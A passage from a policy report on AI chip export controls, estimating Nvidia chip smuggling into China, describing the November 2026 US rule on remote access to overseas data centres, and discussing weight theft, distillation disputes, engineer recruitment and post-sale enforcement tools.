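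The shipments and contracts total about $15 million, less than 1 per cent of Company-1's purchases. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. Even so, the gap suggests that a few large buyers may matter far more than many small ones, though small smugglers may also leave fewer records.

### Chips that TSMC made for Huawei

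Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, obtained AI chips without smuggling Nvidia products. It designs its own, called Ascend, but needed a factory that could make them well. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and in 2020 extended the foreign direct product rule so that TSMC needed a licence to keep making Huawei's designs.

In October 2024 TSMC told the American government about a possible violation, after a chip it had made turned up in a Huawei product. Press reports identified TSMC's customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. In June 2025 CNAS reported that TSMC was under investigation, and cited a Reuters report that it might face a fine of $1 billion or more.

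If the reports are right, TSMC knew what it was making, unlike the Malaysian workshop that machined centrifuge parts, but whoever ordered the chips deceived it about who they were for. In January 2025 BIS therefore told chip factories to presume that certain advanced designs need a licence unless a trusted company designed or packaged them, or the factory can show that they fall below the limits.

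Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials put the quantity at more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a processor. That would be enough for about a million of Huawei's newer processors, which use two dies each, minus any lost in assembly. On paper, each processor is somewhat weaker than an H100. This one route could therefore have given China about as much computing capacity as all the smuggling of Nvidia chips. CNAS counts these chips as Huawei's supply and leaves them out of its smuggling estimate.

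### Estimating the total

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, measured in 8-bit calculations per second. An older A100 counts for about a third of one and a B200 for more than two. Epoch is 90 per cent confident that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity, and the upper end would be more than half.

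A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch combined a model of diversion outside China with a model of resale inside it. Both are Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for each uncertain input and record the spread of the results.

The diversion model starts with publicly reported cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 and Megaspeed for about 111,000, so these two cases make up about nine-tenths of the total. Epoch then adjusts the total downwards because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and upwards because much smuggling goes undetected.

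With Epoch's middle values, 80 per cent of the alleged amount is accurate and investigators have detected 25 per cent of what took place. The sum is then

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the detection rate. It would be about 2.3 million if investigators found only 10 per cent, and 282,000 again if they found 80 per cent, because the two adjustments would then cancel out.

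No one has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch bases its 25 per cent estimate partly on research that puts detection at about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It argues that smuggled chips should be easier to detect than drugs, since catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier deals. That seems reasonable for a company like Megaspeed, whose imports appear in trade records, but less so for someone who sends a single server through Vietnam. A rate of 10 per cent would match the former customs official's guess that Spector cites.

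Epoch gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10–80 per cent in the main text and 10–60 per cent in a note. The model probably uses the narrower one. The note gives a median of 24.5 per cent, and Epoch uses lognormal distributions elsewhere in its calculations. The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the two ends of its 90 per cent interval, which is 24.5 for 10 and 60 but about 28 for 10 and 80. At 60 per cent detection, the simple sum above gives 376,000.

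### Why Epoch's diversion figure is lower

Epoch's diversion model has a median of about 530,000, well below the 900,000 from the simple sum, mainly because it also discounts the two largest cases individually. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips reached China, since the evidence came from journalists rather than prosecutors.

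The middle of each range is about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. Adding about 30,000 from the other cases brings the total to about 191,000, down from 282,000. Multiplying by 0.8 and dividing by 0.25 then gives roughly 610,000. The discounts on these two cases explain more than three-quarters of the gap. Epoch also allows for uncertainty in the smaller cases, which may account for some of the rest.

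The December indictment makes diversion through Megaspeed more believable, so the low end of Epoch's range for that case now looks too low. But Epoch had assumed that Megaspeed and Company-1 were separate companies with different suppliers. Prosecutors now allege that Supermicro servers went to Megaspeed as well, so Epoch may have counted some chips twice.

### The market inside China

The resale model relies on the fact that dealers in China have to advertise. A Wall Street Journal reporter found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in 2024, and a New York Times reporter found a similar number. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. The Financial Times later reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, had sold about $400 million worth in the months when the H20 was restricted.

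Epoch estimates how many chips smugglers sell through dealers by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers and between 204 and 12,000 chips per dealer. A typical combination might be 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, for a total of 120,000. Epoch also assumes about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, while the rest go directly to users who arrange their own imports. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives about 146,000 smuggled chips for the year. For 2025, Epoch widens the range for the number of dealers and allows for much larger dealers during the H20 restriction.

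The resale model's median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide because the model multiplies two very uncertain numbers. Dealers also have reasons to exaggerate their stock, and two of them may be offering the same chips.

Epoch combines the models by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion model. In both models, a few very high results pull the mean above the median, so averaging raises the combined median to 660,000. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two models tend to be wrong for different reasons. But five of the reported cases appear in both models, and some of the servers in the Financial Times report may be the ones that Company-1 bought. Epoch's interval is therefore probably too narrow.

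### How the estimates compare

An earlier CNAS estimate, for 2024 only, put the number of smuggled chips between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS modelled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large quantities directly from server makers, and send some of the chips to China. Prosecutors later described Megaspeed as a firm that offers cloud services and also helps with diversion, which closely resembles the second route.

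CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave a quantity, server listings averaged around 1,200 chips and card listings around 400. This implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected the CNAS number into 2025. The table below shows Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The combined number for CNAS and ChinaTalk is Epoch's attempt to add the two.

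| Period | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), from ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer if we count chips, with 378,000 for CNAS and ChinaTalk together and 466,000 for Epoch. Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about which chips people smuggled. Epoch assumes about 83 per cent of the 2024 chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67 per cent and more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes around half were Blackwells, whereas ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Epoch's mix looks more plausible, because prosecutors have since alleged diversions of B200s, which are Blackwell chips, and the Financial Times found that dealers considered the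 B200 the most popular and widely available model.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk's estimate starts from CNAS's, Epoch's resale model uses CNAS's ranges for the number of dealers and their sales, and all three rely on much the same newspaper reports. If the dealers reporters met in 2024 were unusually large or exaggerated their sales, every estimate would be too high. Epoch's diversion model is the most independent check because most of its estimated volume is based on court records and the count of Megaspeed's imports. It gives the lower of Epoch's two medians.

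Large-scale smuggling almost certainly took place. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment would, in proportion, amount to about 29,000 H100-equivalents in roughly three weeks, and Huang no longer denies that chips have reached China. If the two main cases are broadly accurate, the total by the end of 2025 was probably in the low hundreds of thousands. Whether it was much higher depends on how much smuggling went undetected.

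The share of China's computing power that comes from smuggled chips is also uncertain. CNAS estimated that they made up about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 (range 1 to 40 per cent), whereas Epoch's one-third is a share of China's total stock at the end of 2025. Both estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad, which was generally legal when Epoch published its estimate. BIS moved to restrict the practice in November 2026.

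## Rented computing, copied models and recruited experts

A Chinese AI developer can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time on servers in Malaysia. It can also build on a model that another company paid to train, or hire people who already know how to do the work. Customs officers have nothing to inspect in any of these cases.

### Why renting was lawful

Remote access means using chips in another country over a network, without importing them. The customer sends data and a program to a data centre and gets back the results, which may be a finished AI model. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese internet company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, according to coverage linked in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Parekh (2026),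 in *AI*, discusses a Wall Street Journal report that Malaysian data centres have become a key source of computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that most of what the newspaper described was a system the US government had chosen.

American export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technical information. In January 2009 BIS advised that a company providing computing power over a network was not exporting anything, because the customer receives neither the hardware nor the technology for making it. BIS confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley. A Malaysian company that could legally own H100s could therefore rent them to a Chinese company that could not legally buy them.

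A Chinese company that rented chips abroad to train a commercial model generally broke no American rule, though there were some limits. In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a customer based in China would use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The terms for selling H200s to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers to prevent prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely.

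The government now seems less sure of this. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule contains several "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that served Chinese companies. Some operators may therefore have to defend business they did while relying on the old advice.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS released the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. Unusually, the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, due by 19 January 2027.

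The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives the rationale that a country with access to enough computing power can train and run models that could help it develop weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons and cyber operations.

The rule controls the chips that the data centre uses, rather than simply declaring that renting is an export. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case.

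The control also applies if the use changes later. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve local banks and then wants to lease them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence, even if the chips never move. A foreign server maker cannot avoid the rule by keeping the American share of its product below the usual 25 per cent, because that exemption does not apply here, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centres, exporters and chip factories must also look into who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. This addresses the ownership problem that the Megaspeed case raised.

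"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is then

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or about 95 eight-chip servers. At the price of roughly $270,000 a server implied by the trade records in the previous section, that is about $26 million of hardware.

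A customer can still do quite a lot with 760 H100s. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that fully training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. On 760 chips this would take about five months. That estimate overstates what 760 chips can do, because DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and newer models are much larger. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas the next flagship from DeepSeek's competitor Z.AI reportedly has about 3 trillion. The threshold therefore allows modest training runs but should constrain the largest ones.

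Customers will be tempted to stay just below the threshold, so the rule adds up the computing power in linked data centres, meaning sites networked to share work and data as a single system. A customer could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for answering users' questions with a finished model. The threshold will therefore probably restrict training more than everyday use.

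Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threatens their supply of new chips but gives BIS no way to switch off the ones already installed. The threat should worry a cloud company that plans to keep buying Nvidia's latest products, but it may matter less to an operator prepared to run its existing hardware until it wears out.

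The data-centre control exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network plays next. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat. The exemption spares Chinese shopping and video companies much disruption, but it depends on what the customer does with the chips. A data-centre operator cannot tell this from the hardware, so it would have to monitor the customer's work or take the customer's word for it, much as an exporter relies on an end-user certificate.

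The rule's other main control requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. For Malaysia and Singapore, the licence requirement closes the route that Company-1 and Megaspeed allegedly used, in which a local buyer could order servers without American approval. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the American export control system.

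The new rule also tightens controls on chip factories, leaving designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption that their advanced chips need a licence.

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, with different treatment for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal changes little for almost all chip buyers. It leaves five named countries under a licence requirement, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have covered most of the world.

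The new data-centre control applies only to an export or transfer, which leaves a gap inside the United States. Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access itself.

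### Early effects

The best available account of the rule's effect on Chinese developers comes from unnamed people cited in an article The Business Times carried on 26 November. They said that Moonshot AI usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A total loss has not happened, because the licence deadline is still ahead, and BIS may approve some applications.

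Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. The new rule did not cause that delay, which one person attributed partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another). Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the rule could push the launch into early 2027 or later. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large. If true, this would be a typical response to scarcity, getting more from existing equipment.

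The effect on data centres seems to have been faster. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia asked manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

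Other customers may take up much of the spare capacity. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients, and that the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by only 7 per cent, from $7.72 to $7.19, between the end of October and late November. We would expect a small fall in price if the rule mostly changes who rents the chips. That change would achieve the rule's purpose, although Chinese developers may respond by training at home, perhaps on smuggled chips, and renting abroad only to run the finished models.

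### Stolen weights and open weights

Training an AI model produces a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A trillion weights at eight bits each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Libya's order for a million centrifuge parts needed workshops on several continents, but anyone who obtains a weights file has a complete, working model.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and let customers use the models over the internet. Anyone who wants the weights has to steal them, by hacking the company or getting help from an insider. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 types of attack and judged that stopping the most capable states would take security measures that did not yet fully exist. The best-known losses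 so far have been leaks. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online.

Other developers, including many Chinese companies and some American ones, publish their models' weights, and downloading these "open-weight" models is lawful. Researchers and small companies benefit considerably. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer cannot recall a model after release, and that users can get around its built-in safeguards by training it further. A state weapons laboratory can run a downloaded model on its own machines, where the developer cannot see the questions.

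A copied model still needs chips to run. At eight bits per weight, a model the size of GLM-5.4 would fit in the memory of a single server with eight H200s, but not one with eight H100s. Chip controls can therefore hardly stop a small team from running one copy, but they can limit how many people in a country use the model at once, or how quickly a state can train a better one.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which doesn't require stealing any files. Answers that include the strong model's reasoning are especially useful because they show the steps as well as the result. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over developers that distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

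In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of doing this on an industrial scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not offer in China. By its count, MiniMax conducted more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from technical traces and, in some cases, with help from others in the industry. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence.

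That month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a memo to a House committee on China. It alleged that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had gotten around its access restrictions and collected outputs for distillation.

The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusations. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, in material published with a *Nature* article about its R1 model. It said it had trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding text from other models. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly. This reply covers R1 and its base model, not the later exchanges that Anthropic described.

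Anthropic has since tightened its defences. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the company's October 2026 account. Anthropic said it had cut the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent and banned tens of thousands of accounts, while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate cases. It also warned that the activity would move to other companies if they did not adopt similar measures. The same problem led supplier states to form export control regimes, but here the suppliers are a few competing companies.

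### How much does distillation transfer?

Some of the best evidence comes from DeepSeek's first release of R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1, to train smaller open models. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size extensively by trial and error, without R1's examples, and it solved only 47 per cent. For this kind of problem, training a small model on a stronger model's answers was much more effective than training it by trial and error.

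An earlier experiment had less success with copying. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed human raters at first, but careful tests showed that they had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. The researchers concluded that a better base model mattered more than additional imitation.

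These findings are compatible. Distillation seems to work well when the examples cover the skill being taught and the student model already has a strong base, which it gets from ordinary training on a great deal of computing power. DeepSeek similarly concluded that progress beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more large-scale training by trial and error. A company that only copied would therefore tend to stay behind the model it copied, although a skilled company can add its own improvements.

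Judging by the numbers in Anthropic's allegations, some companies seem to have benefited more than others. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it made with its own models, so they are unlikely to explain much of its success. MiniMax's alleged 13 million would have contributed much more if the company used most of them. These counts are only a rough guide, because one exchange that grades a difficult answer may be more useful than a hundred routine ones.

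Z.AI's missed deadline is another hint that distillation matters. If better safeguards at American companies delayed GLM-5.5, Z.AI must have been relying to some extent on the outputs of those companies' models. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, who described the safeguards as only part of the cause. American developers also have a commercial interest in saying that competitors owe their progress to copying. Distillation seems to save a capable developer time and money, but not to replace chips or skilled staff.

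### What the law covers now

No American control list currently includes model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, had added an entry for certain advanced closed-weight models, in practice those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The entry excluded published weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises that choice for leaving most open development outside the controls. BIS never enforced the entry, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

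The government has nevertheless used export law against closed models, which customers use over the internet without receiving the weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a Foreign Policy in Focus commentary, reports that the directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the government lifted it nearly three weeks later after the company agreed to additional safeguards.

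The directive is hard to reconcile with BIS's older position. As Wiley explains, the agency had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it and received no controlled technology. If foreigners' use of a hosted model now counts as an export, the government can stop it very quickly, but the June episode suggests that doing so may cut off everyone else too.

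The law on distillation is less developed. Distillation can breach a company's terms of service, but the company has to enforce them, and suing a developer in China is unlikely to achieve much. Congress has not enacted the proposed Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, which is aimed at the problem. According to Zhou, the government had not put any Chinese open-model developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October 2026. A House bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, and the pending defence bill contains a similar restriction for the Pentagon. Both restrictions would reduce American use of the models but would not stop anyone from making them.

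Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that members of the administration suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation. Lawfare quotes Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

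### Where controls can still act on open models

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam, a writer for Lawfare, takes a position between these camps. He argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. We can test this by looking at the points where a government could step in, from training to use.

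Computing power is the most promising one. A developer needs thousands of chips in one place to train a leading model, and chips are physical objects that few companies make. The November rule targets computing power, and Moonshot's forecast suggests that Chinese developers take it seriously. But limiting their chips can affect only future models. Everything they have already published remains available, including to states that have never been able to train a good model of their own.

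Access to stronger closed models is another possible chokepoint, since distilling them can improve the next open model. Like the exporters in earlier sections, Anthropic and OpenAI have to decide whether a customer is genuine. Unlike a pump manufacturer, they can watch how the customer uses the product and cut off access at any time. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that governments should drop export controls that fail, and that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

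A government could also require a licence before a developer publishes its model's weights, but only for developers under its own law. The United States can hardly license a release by Z.AI, so the rule would mainly restrain American companies, while users elsewhere would download Chinese models instead. American export law also generally exempts published information, and Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as constitutionally protected speech. Vagle would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

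Once a model has been published, governments can control very little. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check users' identities, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. Governments could pressure the cloud companies that run open models for customers. That would inconvenience ordinary users, but a weapons programme could run the model on a single suitable server of its own.

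Khawam's thesis therefore holds up well for models that do not exist yet. Its practical value depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. If the gap is several months, controls on chips and access can delay when a dangerous capability becomes freely available, but they have to work before anyone in the world publishes the first capable model. Controls on enrichment technology had more time to work, because Khan's customers still needed years to turn drawings into a plant.

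### Recruiting people who know how

Making chips and AI models takes experts, and China has recruited many of them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype machine for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells such machines, and the Dutch government has not let it send any to China. According to the report, recruits received signing bonuses of at least $420,000, and some worked under false names. The team also used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project expected that to take until about 2030.

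This is probably the clearest recent example of people carrying tacit knowledge past an export ban. It also shows how slow that can be, since the project had years to go even with experienced engineers, generous funding and some original parts.

A company can gain from one senior recruit, too. Liang Mong-song helped lead research at TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined its South Korean competitor, Samsung. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017, after the ban had expired, he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. By 2022 SMIC had begun making chips comparable to TSMC's 7-nanometre generation. Liang's experience must have helped, though SMIC also had thousands of other engineers and a great deal of foreign equipment.

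Recruiters sometimes hide who they work for, much as procurement networks use front companies to hide who is buying machine tools. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators said they were investigating 11 Chinese technology companies suspected of poaching engineers illegally, and had searched 34 places and questioned 90 people. They alleged that SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary that looked like an ordinary foreign investment, and then recruited through it. Engineers who answered the subsidiary's advertisements may not have known who would employ them.

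### Secrets taken to a new job

Governments can prosecute someone who takes documents. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two technology companies in China. The case suggests that the infrastructure for training models is worth protecting, as well as the weights. A South Korean court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison in February 2025 for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT.

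Trade-secret cases are hard to win, even with good evidence that information moved from one company to another. In 2018 the United States charged Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed chipmaker, and its Taiwanese partner UMC with stealing memory-chip designs from the American company Micron. Engineers had left Micron's Taiwanese operation for UMC, which was developing technology for Jinhua. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. But in 2024 a judge acquitted Jinhua, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case.

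The export controls on Jinhua had a much quicker effect than the trial. After BIS put the company on the Entity List in October 2018, American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled. Jinhua had a new factory and apparently the designs, but it depended on visiting specialists to install and tune the machines. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have also needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking at certain factories in China, and many left their jobs there when the rule came out. These controls work because American law reaches the specialists or their employers. They do not apply to a Taiwanese or Dutch engineer working independently of an American company.

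### Research and employment

Most knowledge spreads without theft. In early 2025 Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lead its AI research. Later that year Yao Shunyu, a researcher at OpenAI, joined the Chinese internet company Tencent. Both appear to have been ordinary job changes. Such researchers know which ideas failed, how much data a method needs and what to try first, and they can use this knowledge without taking any files.

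Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a new colleague can count as an export, but it is hard to separate an employer's secrets from an employee's general skill. To enforce the distinction, an official would have to know what people said in meetings. Courts are wary of banning people from using their general skills, since that would stop them from earning a living. California, where many AI companies are based, will not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

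Published research is even harder to control, because anyone can read it. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper in 2017. DeepSeek has published many of its methods for training models cheaply, and American developers have studied them. Export rules generally exempt such work, partly to protect free speech and partly because science depends on openness. A government that restricted it would also slow its own researchers, and would have to persuade other countries to restrict it too.

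Keeping Chinese researchers from gaining experience abroad would also have less effect than it once would have. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

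Measures against foreign specialists can help the country they are aimed at. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance, then kept him in the United States for five years, hoping his knowledge would become outdated. He went to China in 1955 and led the development of its first ballistic missiles.

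## Inspection, tracking and penalties after the sale

Nobody could take back what Qian knew about rockets, but a government can still inspect, seize or trace a machine after the sale. It nearly always needs someone else's help to do so.

| Tool | What it can reveal | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier checks and reports | A suspicious order, often before shipment | Manufacturers and their distributors |
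| End-use visits | Whether the goods are at the declared address | The host government and the end user |
| Interdiction | What is in a particular container | Intelligence services, and the port or the ship's flag state |
| Sanctions | Little by themselves, since they target known names | Banks and trading companies |
| Prosecution | How a past scheme worked | Witnesses, and a country willing to arrest the accused |
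| Technical tracking | Where a particular device is | The manufacturer and whoever operates the device |

### Manufacturers that report suspicious orders

In the 1980s the German company Leybold sold vacuum equipment that ended up in foreign nuclear weapons programmes, including Iraq's. In 1992 it adopted a charter that put non-proliferation ahead of profit and began working with the authorities. Manufacturers can help the authorities by reporting even the orders they turn down, because an enquiry contains a specification and a contact address, which may show what a weapons programme is short of.

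After Khan's network was exposed, the IAEA set up a unit to study covert nuclear trade. It later asked governments to let their manufacturers report suspicious enquiries to it. Governments and companies take part voluntarily, so the agency learns little from those that decline.

If one manufacturer turns a buyer away, the buyer can try a competitor or a distributor. Companies may also hesitate to report an order if doing so could draw attention to an earlier sale. To encourage reporting, BIS has since April 2023 treated a company's deliberate failure to disclose a significant possible violation as an aggravating factor when setting a penalty. It also gives companies credit for tips about other companies.

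Few companies design AI chips, so reports from one of them could cover much of the market. But CNAS observes that these companies typically lack the defence industry's experience of exporting sensitive goods. It wants them to require their distributors to run the same customer checks as the companies do. It also suggests that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would give officials a record of later sales as well as the first.

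It also proposes rewarding whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial crime. That programme pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty and has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion since 2011. A reward might have helped at Supermicro, whose compliance staff had grown suspicious of Company-1's orders.

### End-use visits

Before deciding on a licence, a government can send an official to check whether the customer exists and could plausibly use the item. After delivery, an official can go back to check whether the item is there.

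The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the Commerce Department had completed post-delivery checks on 428 of the 7,680 licences it approved for dual-use exports to countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, about 6 per cent. The auditors also found that officials often did not check whether customers were obeying their licence conditions, that some officials lacked the technical training to judge, and that some customers did not know about the conditions. Other supplier states have started post-delivery visits more recently, including Switzerland in 2012 and Germany in 2015, but those two programmes mainly cover weapons rather than dual-use goods.

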